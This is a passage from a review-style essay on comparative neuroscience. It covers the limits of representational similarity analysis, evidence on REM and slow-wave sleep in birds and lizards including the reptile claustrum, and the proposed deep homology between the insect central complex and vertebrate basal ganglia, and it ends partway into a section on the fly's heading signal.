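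Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden activity can take very different forms while the network still performs its task. In one network, the hidden patterns for a set of items form the shape of an elephant when plotted, but the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy. They also trained a nonlinear network on handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activity for 1,024 images until the patterns resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

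If a network solves its task with the smallest possible connection strengths, the training data completely determine its representational similarity matrix. The same is true of a network that minimizes its hidden activity together with its output connections. Two networks of the same kind that compute the same function will therefore have the same matrix. Networks of different kinds generally won't match perfectly, even if their outputs are identical.

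In these linear networks, resistance to random changes in the connections pushes a network towards a solution with a fixed matrix, while good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs do not. Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why separate systems often develop similar representations. Biological synapses fluctuate, so brains may need this robustness, in which case RSA may be more informative about brains than the elephants suggest. That is a reasonable hope, but Braun and colleagues warn against assuming it without evidence.

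A low similarity score is weak evidence against functional equivalence. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that networks with the same function can have arbitrarily different matrices because one contains duplicated features or features irrelevant to the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that simple features can dominate a network's activity. Two networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other than to a third network that computed only simple features.

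### The same scores with different organisation

The matrix does not record what each neuron does. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether RSA would detect a change in how a network distributes a task across its units. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra training signal that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network reached about 98.5% accuracy.

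The team compared them with standard measures and one they developed. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarity between stimuli, much as RSA does. Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales one system's patterns to fit the other's. The new measure, based on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, treats each unit as a point, places units with similar responses near each other, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. Each score is the similarity to ordinary networks, averaged over 20 trained networks of each kind.

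| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The two kinds of network did not differ significantly on the first three measures, but they differed greatly on the fourth. They also behaved slightly differently on heavily blurred digits, with average accuracies of 31.8% and 28.2%.

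Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons could produce nearly the same scores as the whole population in data from the mouse retina and visual cortex. A high score between two brain areas could therefore depend on a minority of neurons in each. Electrodes add to this risk because they are biased towards large, active neurons.

The two kinds of network recognise digits equally well, so they are equivalent in that role at a coarse level of description but not at the level of single units. Bertram and colleagues tested only one small type of network with one extra training signal, and acknowledge that the result may not hold for larger networks or other kinds of training.

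### What a high score supports

Defenders of RSA can reply that its matrices were never meant to reveal mechanisms. Dujmović and colleagues report that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen consider it an advantage that RSA discards information about individual neurons, because a later area can use the arrangement of the patterns regardless of which neurons carry it. The arrangement also has some connection with perception. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that objects that evoke similar patterns in human inferior temporal cortex tend to look similar to people, and that these patterns predicted people's judgments better than activity in early visual cortex or a range of computational models did.

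Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations. On this view, two systems with the same dissimilarity matrix represent the stimuli alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the score would still depend on which stimuli researchers chose, and that most neuroscientists want to know whether a system uses shape or gloss. Both replies seem right to me. The philosophical view may be a good account of what "representing alike" means, but it doesn't help decide whether two areas play the same role.

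A high similarity score supports the claim that two systems group the tested stimuli alike. It doesn't establish that they use the same features, do the same thing with them, or would group other stimuli alike. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) adds that later regions may not have access to the whole pattern that researchers measure, so even a real grouping may not affect behaviour. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes comparing the structure of two systems' representations from establishing that a feature is represented at all.

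A high similarity score between the NCL and the PFC would strengthen the evidence from single neurons, because it would be based on the whole recorded population's responses to all the stimuli. But it would support equivalence with the PFC in particular only if the NCL matched the PFC better than it matched other monkey areas, and better than other bird areas matched the PFC. Without these comparisons, a high score might reflect only the demands of the task.

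The same limits apply to artificial networks. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank networks by their resemblance to the brain, measured by how well their activity predicts that of recorded neurons. The prediction usually relies on linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best fits each neuron. In the simulations by Braun and colleagues, networks that computed the same function predicted each other only slightly better on average than networks that computed different ones. Prediction depended more on the kind of solution, and networks whose hidden activity included irrelevant information predicted others well, whatever function they computed. A high rank is therefore not good evidence that a network processes images as a brain does.

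### Better stimuli and better models

The most direct fix is to change the stimuli, as in the worked example. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* calls for altering images so that suspected confounds no longer occur together. Researchers can also use what the psychologist Tal Golan and colleagues call "controversial stimuli", on which rival models make different predictions. But natural photographs contain a huge number of features, and researchers can only separate the ones they have thought of.

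A second repair is to compare the brain's matrix with matrices built from hypotheses, instead of with one from another complex system. In the worked example, a researcher would build one matrix for "animal or not" and another for "green or not", then test statistically which fits the recordings better. The two matrices are identical for the original pictures, so no amount of data could separate the hypotheses, but they differ once the backgrounds are changed. Statistical comparison of models therefore depends on stimuli that distinguish the hypotheses. It can also go wrong for other reasons. Bertram and colleagues cite simulations by Avitan and Golan in which the model that scored highest under linear regression was often not the one that had generated the data.

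*Representation with a capital 'R'* distinguishes representations that merely encode information from those the rest of the system uses, and proposes modeling how the system reads that information out. For the NCL, this would mean testing whether a model given only the NCL activity that the arcopallium could receive predicts which key the bird pecks, including on error trials. This comes closer to testing the NCL's role than any comparison of matrices, but it would still need support from lesion or drug experiments.

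Using several measures also helps, but Bertram and colleagues cite work showing that common measures often rank the same systems differently, and that CKA is biased towards its maximum when there are many neurons and few stimuli, as is often the case. They recommend reporting how a population is organized alongside how well its activity matches another's. Some measures compare how activity unfolds over time instead of averaging it. All of these measures are easier to apply to an artificial network than to a brain, because researchers can record every unit, show the network as many pictures as they like, and remove parts of it to find out which ones matter.

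## Sleep rhythms and brain dynamics as a criterion

Representational similarity analysis usually averages activity over time, so it ignores rhythms. The dynamics criterion treats two brain areas as more likely to be functionally equivalent if their activity rises, falls and repeats in similar ways. Sleep is the best-studied case. A sleeping brain produces large, regular waves without any training, so a match between species can't result from teaching both the same task, as it might for the crows and monkeys.

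Most of the evidence comes from the local field potential (LFP), the combined voltage that many neurons produce around an electrode. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures a similar signal from the scalp or the surface of the brain.

### What produces the waves in mammals

Mammals alternate between non-REM sleep and REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. In non-REM sleep, large slow waves occur in the neocortex about 0.5 to 4 times a second. They arise because many cortical neurons switch together between an "up" state, in which they fire in bursts, and a silent "down" state. The waves are stronger after a long time awake, so researchers use them to measure the need for sleep. Non-REM sleep also includes spindles, short bursts of faster waves at 10 to 15 a second. In REM sleep, the eyes dart, the muscles go slack, and cortical activity closely resembles that of waking. Humans go through four or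 five cycles of non-REM and REM sleep each night, each lasting about 90 minutes.

Non-REM sleep also includes sharp-wave ripples, which come from the hippocampus. Neurons in the CA3 region fire a burst that strongly excites the dendrites of CA1 neurons. The current flowing into those dendrites appears in the LFP as a large, brief dip, the sharp wave. At the same time, a fast oscillation called the ripple appears around the CA1 cell bodies, at roughly 100 to 200 cycles a second according to the review *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*. During these events, neurons repeat activity patterns from waking at a faster speed, which may help consolidate memories.

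Slow waves and sharp waves come from different circuits, but an LFP records only the combined activity of many neurons. Any large group of neurons that receives strong input at the same moment could produce a dip like a sharp wave, so the shape of a wave is weak evidence about the circuit that produced it.

### Two sleep states in birds

Researchers now generally accept that birds have both non-REM and REM sleep. Slow waves appear in the EEG over the hyperpallium of sleeping pigeons, and researchers have also recorded them in the DVR of anaesthetised birds. Neither region has the six layers of the neocortex, so slow waves don't require them. Some effects of sleep also seem to be similar in birds and mammals. *Budgerigars have complex sleep structure similar to that of mammals* cites studies that link sleep to song learning in zebra finches and to memory consolidation in starlings.

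REM sleep is timed differently in birds. Episodes typically last less than 10 seconds, but a pigeon has hundreds of them a night. To find out which parts of the brain are active during these episodes, Ungurean, Behroozi and colleagues (2023), in *Wide-spread brain activation and reduced CSF flow during avian REM sleep*, scanned 15 sleeping pigeons with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. After 18 days of getting used to the noise and to having their heads fixed in place, the birds fell asleep within minutes. The team identified sleep states from video. They classified a bird with closed eyelids as being in non-REM sleep if its face was still, and in REM sleep if its eyes, pupils or bill moved rapidly.

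Compared with non-REM sleep, REM sleep activated most of the sensory areas of the pallium, the striatum, the arcopallium and most of the front part of the NCL. This broadly resembles the pattern in humans, but it adds little to the case for matching the NCL with the PFC because so many other areas were also active. The result also depends on averaging many REM episodes, since the scanner took one image every 4 seconds and a typical episode covered only two or three images.

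Ungurean and colleagues point out two mismatches between pigeons and mammals. In mammals, the lateral geniculate nucleus, a visual relay in the thalamus, takes part in a characteristic wave of REM sleep. It was not active in the pigeons, but a relay on their other visual pathway was. The pigeon hippocampus was about equally active in REM and non-REM sleep, whereas some human studies found more activity there in REM sleep and a mouse study found less. The second mismatch is less of a problem because the findings in mammals also differ from one another.

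The boundary between REM and non-REM sleep is also less sharp than the usual accounts suggest. *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* describes recordings inside the mouse cortex in which slow waves continued during REM sleep in the layers of primary sensory areas that receive input from the thalamus. Researchers who record only from those layers could therefore misjudge which state an animal is in.

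### Two alternating states in a lizard

Birds and mammals are the only living vertebrates that keep a constant high body temperature, and for a long time they were also the only ones in which researchers had convincingly found both REM and non-REM sleep. Some researchers therefore proposed that the two lineages evolved these states separately, as a consequence of being warm-blooded. Finding the same states in a cold-blooded reptile would weaken that proposal.

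Shein-Idelson, Ondracek and colleagues (2016), in *Slow waves, sharp waves, ripples, and REM in sleeping dragons*, implanted fine electrodes in the cortex and dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) of five Australian bearded dragons (*Pogona vitticeps*) and recorded for 18 to 20 hours at a time. For 6 to 10 hours each night, the local field potential (LFP) alternated between two patterns. One consisted of large, slow dips, each with a short burst of firing at more than 70 cycles a second. The other was fast, irregular activity like that of waking, and the lizards' eyes moved mainly during this phase.

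The team measured the alternation as the ratio of the LFP's power below 4 Hz to its power between 10 and 30 Hz. The ratio rose and fell about every 80 seconds at a room temperature of 27 °C, which gave up to 350 cycles a night. The period was over 100 seconds in an animal recorded at about 25 °C and about 60 seconds in one recorded at 32 °C. Neurons in the DVR were almost silent between the dips of the first phase and fired about as much in the second phase as during waking.

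The dips with their bursts looked like slower sharp-wave ripples, so the team expected them to come from the lizard's hippocampus, which lies in its cortex. Scans and small marker lesions showed that the electrodes recording them were in the front part of the DVR. Cortical neurons fired less just before each sharp wave, then more, and their firing peaked about 400 milliseconds after firing in the DVR did. The team found no spindles.

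The location may explain why earlier studies of reptiles missed these states. *Temperature-robust rapid eye movement and slow wave sleep*, which describes a similar alternation in another lizard, *Laudakia vulgaris*, notes that most of those studies used EEG electrodes above the dorsal pallium. Electrodes there would pick up DVR activity poorly.

### The claustrum as the source of the sharp waves

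Norimoto, Fenk and colleagues (2020), in *A claustrum in reptiles and its role in slow-wave sleep*, traced the lizard's sharp waves to the front inner end of the DVR. An electrode there detected the waves up to 200 milliseconds before electrodes elsewhere in the DVR. Slices of DVR kept alive in a dish also produced the waves. When the team cut the slices into smaller pieces, only those from the front inner end still produced them, at about the same rate as whole slices.

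The team then measured gene activity in single cells from this region and matched each cell with the most similar type in the mouse brain. In one of the region's two groups of cells, 63% matched the mouse claustrum, and in the other, 75% did. Like the mammalian claustrum, the region has widespread connections with the rest of the forebrain. The team concluded that it is the reptile homologue of the claustrum. They also found a counterpart in turtles, where it forms a curved sheet instead of a compact cluster and its neurons have a different shape. Slices of the turtle claustrum also produced sharp-wave ripples, so the ripples seem to depend little on how the cells are arranged.

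To test whether the waves depend on the claustrum, Norimoto and colleagues injected ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills neurons, into one or both claustra of three lizards. When they damaged only one claustrum, they injected salt solution on the other side as a control. In the following nights, sharp waves almost disappeared from the DVR on the damaged side but continued on the undamaged side.

The two sleep states still alternated, with fast activity rising and falling in its normal rhythm in both hemispheres, including in animals with both claustra damaged. The claustrum is therefore necessary for sharp waves in the DVR but not for the cycle that switches them on and off. The slices support this conclusion, because they produced sharp waves without the regular interruptions seen in a sleeping lizard.

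Later work from the same laboratory, led by Gilles Laurent, suggests that the cycle comes from deeper in the brain. *Central pattern generator control of a vertebrate ultradian sleep rhythm* reports that pulses of light reset the cycle, as they would reset a central pattern generator. Such circuits, like those that control breathing, produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. The fast waves of the REM-like phase originate in the midbrain or upstream of it, and the two hemispheres compete to lead them.

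*Sleep homeostasis in lizards and the role of the cortex* (2025) reports that bearded dragons kept awake for 7 hours had a stronger LFP than usual when they finally slept, as mammals do. Removing the cortex eliminated this rebound, but normal sleep looked the same, so general damage from the operation is an unlikely explanation. The features covered by a single name such as "slow-wave sleep" therefore depend on different structures. The sharp waves depend on the claustrum, the alternation probably depends on the midbrain or brainstem, and the response to lost sleep depends on the cortex.

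### Which mammalian structure the lizard claustrum resembles

The lizard claustrum produces waves that resemble those of the mammalian hippocampus in shape, but it is homologous to the mammalian claustrum. The lizard also has its own hippocampus, which receives fibres from the claustrum but sends none directly back.

The first comparison would support functional equivalence only if the lizard's sharp waves did what hippocampal ones do, which is probably to help consolidate memories. The lesion experiment measured brain activity, not memory, so it didn't test this. Shein-Idelson and colleagues noted in 2016 that there was no functional or anatomical argument for giving the DVR a hippocampus-like role.

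Some evidence supports the second comparison. *Human lesions and animal studies link the claustrum to perception* (2022) considers the mammalian claustrum a promising candidate for regulating slow waves because it connects with frontal areas where these waves can begin. Norimoto and colleagues also cite rodent experiments in which the claustrum quietened the cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons. In lizards, too, cortical neurons briefly fall silent around each sharp wave. The homologous structures may therefore have related roles in sleep, even though their best-known waves look different. The mammalian evidence is tentative, however, because it is difficult to stimulate or damage the claustrum without affecting neighbouring structures.

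Classifying the lizard's waves by shape is also unreliable. In *Partial homologies between sleep states in lizards, mammals, and birds*, Libourel, Barrillot and colleagues (2018) repeated the bearded dragon recordings in one animal and got the same result. But in the Argentine tegu, a lizard from a different family, they found sharp waves with quite different properties.

| Wave | Where it occurs | Duration | Frequency |
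|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian hippocampal sharp wave | Hippocampus and neighbouring areas | 40–100 ms | 1–60 a minute |
| Mammalian cortical slow wave | Most of the neocortex | 0.25–2 s for a full cycle | 0.5–4 a second |
| Bearded dragon sharp wave | Claustrum, spreading through the DVR | 100–400 ms (half-width) | One every 1–3 s |
| Tegu sharp wave | All the forebrain areas recorded | Under 50 ms | About 1 a minute |

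The tegu's waves resemble hippocampal sharp waves in duration and frequency, while the dragon's are closer to cortical slow waves. But the tegu's waves appeared throughout the forebrain, which is more typical of slow waves. Libourel and colleagues concluded that shape, timing and response to drugs were not enough to determine which mammalian wave either lizard has, or whether the lizards' waves are a third kind. Norimoto and colleagues have since identified the source of the dragon's waves through experiments, which measuring the waves' shape could not have done.

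### Common origin or partial correspondence

Laurent's group argued in 2016 that the two sleep states and the circuits that control them evolved in an early amniote. The lineage leading to lizards separated early from the one leading to birds. If lizards, birds and mammals all have the two states, a single origin in their common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than three separate origins. *Interhemispheric competition during sleep* suggests that the origins may go back 500 million years, since fish also have two-phase sleep.

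This argument assumes that the lizard's states are the same as those of mammals, and findings in the tegu challenge that assumption. Tegus also have two sleep states, but the second contains a previously undescribed 15-Hz oscillation instead of the wake-like activity of the dragon's REM-like phase. It came in bursts of about 4 seconds with no regular cycle. Some features of the second state matched REM sleep. The eyes moved more often than in the first state (13 times a minute, against 9), and a high dose of fluoxetine, an antidepressant that suppresses REM sleep in mammals, greatly reduced the second state. Libourel and colleagues took this as evidence that the two states have a common origin but have diverged widely in form, even among lizards.

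They also doubted that the dragon's second phase was REM sleep. Eye movements and fast, irregular activity also occur in quiet waking, so brief awakenings could look the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to test how easily the animal wakes in each phase. The same doubt applies to *Non-invasive wireless electroencephalographic recording of the sleep–wake cycle* (2026), which describes a REM-like state in a giant tortoise and counts it as support for homology. It identifies the state by fast, irregular activity without locomotion, which a tortoise resting awake would also show.

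Bergel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-dependent infraslow rhythms are evolutionarily conserved across reptiles and mammals*, propose that the dragon's sleep cycle instead matches an infraslow rhythm (one with a period of more than 10 seconds) within mammalian non-REM sleep. In this rhythm, the strength of the brain's faster waves rises and falls about every 50 seconds, along with heart rate and arousal. *Coordinated infraslow neural and cardiac oscillations mark fragility and offline periods* had already compared the two. If this match is right, the dragon's two phases are the high and low points of one non-REM rhythm, and neither corresponds to REM sleep.

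Bergel and colleagues found the rhythm in all seven lizard species they recorded, and in pigeons, rats and humans during non-REM sleep. Its average period was about 113 seconds in the lizards and about 50 seconds in each of the warm-blooded species, and body temperature accounted for most of the difference. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which warming shortened the dragon's cycle to 60 seconds. Ultrasound imaging in four bearded dragons and four mice showed that blood volume rose and fell across the whole brain in time with the rhythm. In the mice, this coupling was stronger in non-REM than in REM sleep. Sleeping chameleons tended to open their eyes at the peak of the cycle, which suggests a brief arousal in which the animal checks its surroundings.

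This is the best evidence so far on what the lizard's cycle is, but the match is not exact. Blood volume rose about 10 seconds before the fast brain activity in dragons and about 3 seconds after it in mice. If neural activity draws in blood, blood volume should rise second, as it did in mice, so something else may drive the change in dragons. Heart rate rose with fast activity in humans and most of the lizards but fell in dragons, rats and mice. The tegu also had the rhythm in this study, although the 2018 study, which shared several researchers, had found no regular cycle in tegus. This might be because the 2018 analysis used a ratio of slow to fast waves and the later one used fast waves alone, in which case the result depends on the measure.

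The two sides disagree about whether amniotes inherited the alternation of non-REM and REM sleep or only the infraslow rhythm. Laurent's group has since acknowledged that it may have been only the infraslow rhythm. If so, the lizard evidence no longer counts against the idea that REM sleep evolved separately in birds and mammals. *Budgerigars have complex sleep structure similar to that of mammals* favours an intermediate position, in which the two lineages developed similar sleep in parallel from a shared starting point.

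Octopuses and cuttlefish complicate the argument from parsimony. They also alternate between quiet sleep and an active state with twitches and changes of skin colour, but their lineage split from that of vertebrates long before the first amniotes. Either two-state sleep is far older than the amniotes or it can evolve more than once. If it can evolve more than once, its presence in three amniote groups is weaker evidence that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

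### When a rhythm is evidence of equivalence

Common inheritance can weaken the evidence from a shared rhythm, as it can the evidence from shared chemistry. If all amniotes inherited an infraslow rhythm that sweeps through the whole brain, finding it in both the NCL and the PFC would not show any particular similarity between those two areas, because it would also be present in the NCL's neighbours and in the visual cortex. Slow waves are also weak evidence because they occur across most of the neocortex.

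Choosing what to look for creates another bias. *Multi-channel recordings reveal age-related differences* points out that researchers first defined the main features of sleep in mammals and then searched for them in birds and reptiles. This approach is more likely to find similarities than features without a mammalian counterpart, such as the tegu's 15-Hz oscillation.

A rhythm becomes useful evidence when researchers also know what generates it and what it does. The lizard work has revealed more about the generator than the effect. Recordings suggested a link with the hippocampus, and slices and lesions then traced the waves to the claustrum. The rebound after lost sleep is a start on the effect, because it shows that the activity responds to the animal's need for sleep and doesn't just look familiar. Libourel and colleagues found that after 9 hours of sleep deprivation, tegus also spent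 more time in the state with sharp waves, and the waves became more frequent during sleep. The two lizards may therefore be alike in how sleep responds to need, despite their very different waves.

Equivalent work on the NCL would start with its own rhythms, including the slow fluctuations recorded in pigeons moving through a maze. Researchers would need to find out whether the NCL generates these rhythms or receives them from elsewhere, for example by silencing it and recording from its neighbours. They could then disrupt the rhythm during the delay of a colour memory task without changing the neurons' average firing rate. If the birds forgot the colour, and monkeys did too when the matching prefrontal rhythm was disrupted, the shared rhythm would be evidence of a shared role. If the birds remembered it, the rhythm might be a by-product of the circuit, and matching it with one in the PFC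 would be little help in working out what either area does.

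## The insect central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia

Insects have no pallium, thalamus or basal ganglia, so anatomists have few homologous landmarks for comparing insect and vertebrate brains. *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (Strausfeld and Hirth, 2013) nevertheless argues that the central complex, a group of regions on the midline of the insect brain, shares an evolutionary origin with the basal ganglia. It also argues that both structures select and maintain actions. The claims about origin and function need separate tests.

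### What deep homology implies

Insect and vertebrate legs are a standard example of deep homology. A fly's leg has an external skeleton and a mouse's has internal bones, and most biologists think that the last common ancestor of flies and mice had no legs. But related genes control the growth of both. *Distal-less* in flies and its *Dlx* relatives in vertebrates are active towards the tip of the growing limb, and signals of the hedgehog family help to set its front and back. The legs are not homologous as legs, but they evolved using genes that both lineages inherited from their common ancestor.

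The example leaves open what the common ancestor used the genes for. It may have had a simpler outgrowth, or the genes may only have marked out regions of its body. The comparison of brains has the same uncertainty. On the weakest reading of deep homology, the ancestor of insects and vertebrates had genes that marked out the front of its nervous system. On the strongest, it had a small circuit for choosing actions, which became the central complex in one lineage and the basal ganglia in the other. Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, suggest the strongest reading but call it speculation. Strausfeld and Hirth co-wrote the paper, so it develops their case and does not test it independently.

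### The two structures

The fly's central complex has four main parts. The protocerebral bridge is a strip of 18 modules, nine on each side of the midline. It sends fibres to the fan-shaped body, which connects with the ellipsoid body and a pair of small noduli. Neurons running between these parts form columns, each corresponding to one segment of the space around the insect. Other neurons spread across the columns in layers and carry information about what is happening, regardless of direction. The complex sends its output through the lateral accessory lobes on either side, which influence the neurons that carry commands to the legs and wings.

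In the basal ganglia, the striatum receives input from the cortex and the thalamus. The output nuclei steadily inhibit the thalamus and the movement centres of the brainstem. Some striatal neurons inhibit the output nuclei directly, which releases a movement from this inhibition. Others act through an indirect pathway that tends to maintain it. Dopamine excites direct-pathway neurons through D1 receptors and dampens indirect-pathway neurons through D2 receptors. Lampreys, jawless fish from an early branch of the vertebrates, have the same loops through the thalamus and pallium, so the arrangement is very old.

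### The case for a shared origin

Strausfeld and Hirth begin with the embryo, where both structures grow from the basal part of the forebrain under a genetic program they consider conserved. *The Tiny Drosophila Melanogaster for the Biggest Answers in Huntington's Disease*, a review of fly research on the disease, lists genes involved in building the striatum that have fly counterparts. They include *Dlx1/2* and *Nkx2.1*, which helped researchers identify the basal ganglia of birds.

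Fiore and colleagues add that a neuron's parent cell and time of birth determine its identity in both structures. In the fly, for example, one stem cell always produces the same six neurons of the ellipsoid body and accessory lobes in the same order. In rats, a striatal neuron's birth date helps determine which compartment it joins. But the mouse neocortex also produces its cell types in sequence, and nobody takes that as a sign that it is related to the central complex.

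The two circuits share some chemistry. Most ellipsoid body neurons release GABA, as most striatal neurons do, and both systems send inhibitory signals to an area that supplies dopamine. Fiore and colleagues also propose that the accessory lobes correspond to the thalamus and motor areas, and that the gall, a small neighbouring region, corresponds to the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei of the basal ganglia. They acknowledge that nobody knew the pathways inside the ellipsoid body or the gall's exact targets there. The insect version of the direct and indirect pathways, the most distinctive feature of basal ganglia wiring, was therefore a prediction.

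Their account of action selection relies on attractors, which are states that a network tends to settle into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a basin. Parallel loops compete until the network settles into one basin, so the animal performs one action instead of two incompatible ones. In one form of learning, bursts of dopamine deepen the basin of an action that has just been rewarded. Slower changes in dopamine affect all the basins together and make the current choice easier or harder to change.

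The evidence for the insect half of this account is uneven, because most of what researchers know about dopamine as a teaching signal in flies comes from studies of smell memory, which depends on the mushroom bodies rather than the central complex. A 2015 review, *Decision-making and action selection in insects*, accordingly compares the basal ganglia with the insect's smell-learning pathway. Its reasoning also weakens the inference from shared function to shared ancestry. Even if the deep homology is real, both lineages have evolved new senses, movements and behaviour since they separated, so the mechanisms they share may be general solutions to the problem of making decisions.

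### Similar disorders

Strausfeld and Hirth report that damage to either the central complex or the basal ganglia can cause abnormal movement, poor memory, attention deficits, affective disorders and disturbed sleep. The evidence on movement is the most specific. Mutant flies with a malformed fan-shaped body and ellipsoid body walk slowly and in circles. Cockroaches lose the ability to start walking voluntarily when venom containing inhibitory transmitters reaches the central complex. The rest of the body can still produce the movements, since a cockroach whose brain is disconnected from its nerve cord walks forward when something touches its abdomen. However, it cannot change direction in response to a new cue. Similarly, a cat without its cerebrum walks normally on a treadmill but cannot adjust its gait to a new stimulus.

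Damage to many parts of a vertebrate brain disturbs sleep, memory or attention, so the other disorders on the list are not specific to the basal ganglia. The flies' circling also has more than one explanation, because a fly that could no longer tell which way it was facing would struggle to walk straight. The failure to start walking is harder to explain this way and more closely resembles the effects of Parkinson's disease.

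These disorders provide little evidence about ancestry. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) warn in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* that similar function can mislead anatomists about homology when traits evolved separately.

### Swapped genes and shared switches

Experiments that move genes between species provide more direct evidence of inheritance. *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, 2020), which Strausfeld and Hirth also co-wrote, summarises several. Fly embryos without the gene *orthodenticle* do not form a normal brain, but the human version, *OTX2*, restores brain formation. The fly gene can also replace its mouse relatives in head and forebrain development. Fly *engrailed* can replace a mouse gene at the boundary between the midbrain and hindbrain.

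These swaps show that the proteins can still substitute for each other after more than 500 million years, but not that the ancestor had the structures they help to build. When Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse gene *Pax6* in parts of developing flies that do not normally form eyes, the flies grew extra compound eyes like their own. The mouse gene started eye development, but the fly's genome determined what kind of eye formed. Likewise, a fly gene put into a mouse helps to build a mouse brain.

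Bridi and colleagues then looked for inherited enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on. They took the DNA that switches on three genes at a boundary in the fly embryo's brain, which they consider the counterpart of the midbrain-hindbrain boundary. They searched the mouse and human genomes for stretches of at least 55 letters that were at least 62% identical to this DNA, and found matches next to the related gene in each case. For two of the genes, they identified a human enhancer that is active at the midbrain-hindbrain boundary in mouse embryos.

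The team also traced the boundary cells into the adult fly, where they form a centre that processes sound, gravity and touch from the antennae. Blocking the output of neurons in this centre made flies worse at climbing after they were shaken to the bottom of a tube, and some struggled to right themselves. In vertebrates, balance also depends on structures that develop around the midbrain-hindbrain boundary.

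A switch shared by flies and humans is much better evidence of common descent than a shared function. However, the team used a permissive sequence threshold and did not put the fly switches into mice, as Hecker and colleagues did with chicken enhancers. The boundaries also differ in that a signal called FGF8 organises the growth of the vertebrate region, whereas its fly relatives seem only to maintain the boundary. The team concludes that the cerebellum, which grows from this region, is a vertebrate innovation. Most importantly, the switches belong to circuits for balance, so although they make an inherited plan for the brain more plausible in general, they are not evidence about the central complex.

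### Whether the ancestor had a brain

The strong reading of deep homology requires that insects and vertebrates inherited a circuit from their common ancestor. Northcutt (2012), in *Evolution of centralized nervous systems*, compared living animals and concluded that this ancestor had only a diffuse nerve net, and that brains evolved independently at least four times. *Cephalopod Brains*, a review of octopus and squid brains, estimates that nervous systems became centralised more than five times. If these accounts are right, the ancestor had no action-selection centre, although it could still have had many of the genes involved.

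The main evidence on the other side is that several of the same patterning genes are active in similar parallel bands along the developing nerve cord in vertebrates, flies and at least one annelid worm. *Unfolding the ventral nerve center of chaetognaths* reports that biologists have regarded such similarities as some of the most concrete evidence that the nerve cord evolved once.

Martín-Durán, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Convergent evolution of bilaterian nerve cords*, tested this in animals with other kinds of nervous system. Among the xenacoelomorphs, a group of simple marine worms, some species have only a nerve net, some have nerve cords along the back or the belly, and others have several pairs of cords around the body. The expression of the patterning genes did not correspond to these differences. The team concluded that the similar cords of vertebrates and flies evolved independently.

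Velvet worms, close relatives of the arthropods, gave a similar result. *Expression of NK cluster genes in the onychophoran Euperipatoides rowelli* reports that five of the genes had expression patterns that seemed unrelated to the anatomy of the nervous system. If the ancestor had a nerve cord patterned like a fly's, the pattern must have either disappeared in several lineages or disappeared once and returned in arthropods. It is simpler to suppose that the ancestor never had it, although the simplest evolutionary history is not always the true one.

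Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, explain that biologists can reconstruct an ancestor's nervous system from its genes only if a particular gene network goes with a particular anatomy. But animals with fairly simple nervous systems have patterning networks about as complex as those of animals with brains. The genes may have divided the body surface into regions long before they had any role in a central complex or a striatum.

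Most of this evidence is about nerve cords, so it does not directly refute a claim about the forebrain. *Revisiting nerve nets*, a 2026 review, also criticises the method behind the claims of multiple origins, because many analyses, including Northcutt's, assign a whole phylum to one of two states, nerve net or centralised. It describes the question as still open. In 2013, *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* reported that most researchers favoured a single origin.

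Strausfeld and Hirth do not accept convergence as an explanation. They argue that common descent is more parsimonious because nobody has plausibly explained how convergence could produce so many detailed similarities at once, from gene activity to disorders. This argument would be strong if the similarities were independent and equally detailed, but some of them are related. A network that has to settle on one option probably needs inhibition, and if the network fails, the animal will move abnormally. The inhibitory circuits and the movement disorders are therefore partly the same evidence counted twice.

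Parsimony also depends on which animals researchers include. Thoen, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Insect-Like Organization of the Stomatopod Central Complex*, report that mantis shrimps have a central complex much like an insect's, that spiders, centipedes and velvet worms have homologous but different versions, and that some annelids and flatworms have comparable midline regions. This supports a very old origin for the insect structure. Lampreys have basal ganglia, but the vertebrates' closest invertebrate relatives provide no similar series. Bridi and colleagues suggest that these relatives may have lost parts of their brains. That is possible, but establishing that the bird and mammal striatum are homologous did not require such an assumption.

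### The fly's compass

A heading signal found in the ellipsoid body raised a different difficulty for the claim about function. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) recorded from the ellipsoid body of flies that walked on a ball with their heads held still, surrounded by a visual display. At any moment, neurons in one part of this ring-shaped structure were active. As the fly turned, this bump of activity moved around the ring, following the fly's heading relative to visible landmarks. It kept tracking the fly's turns in darkness, though with growing errors, and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

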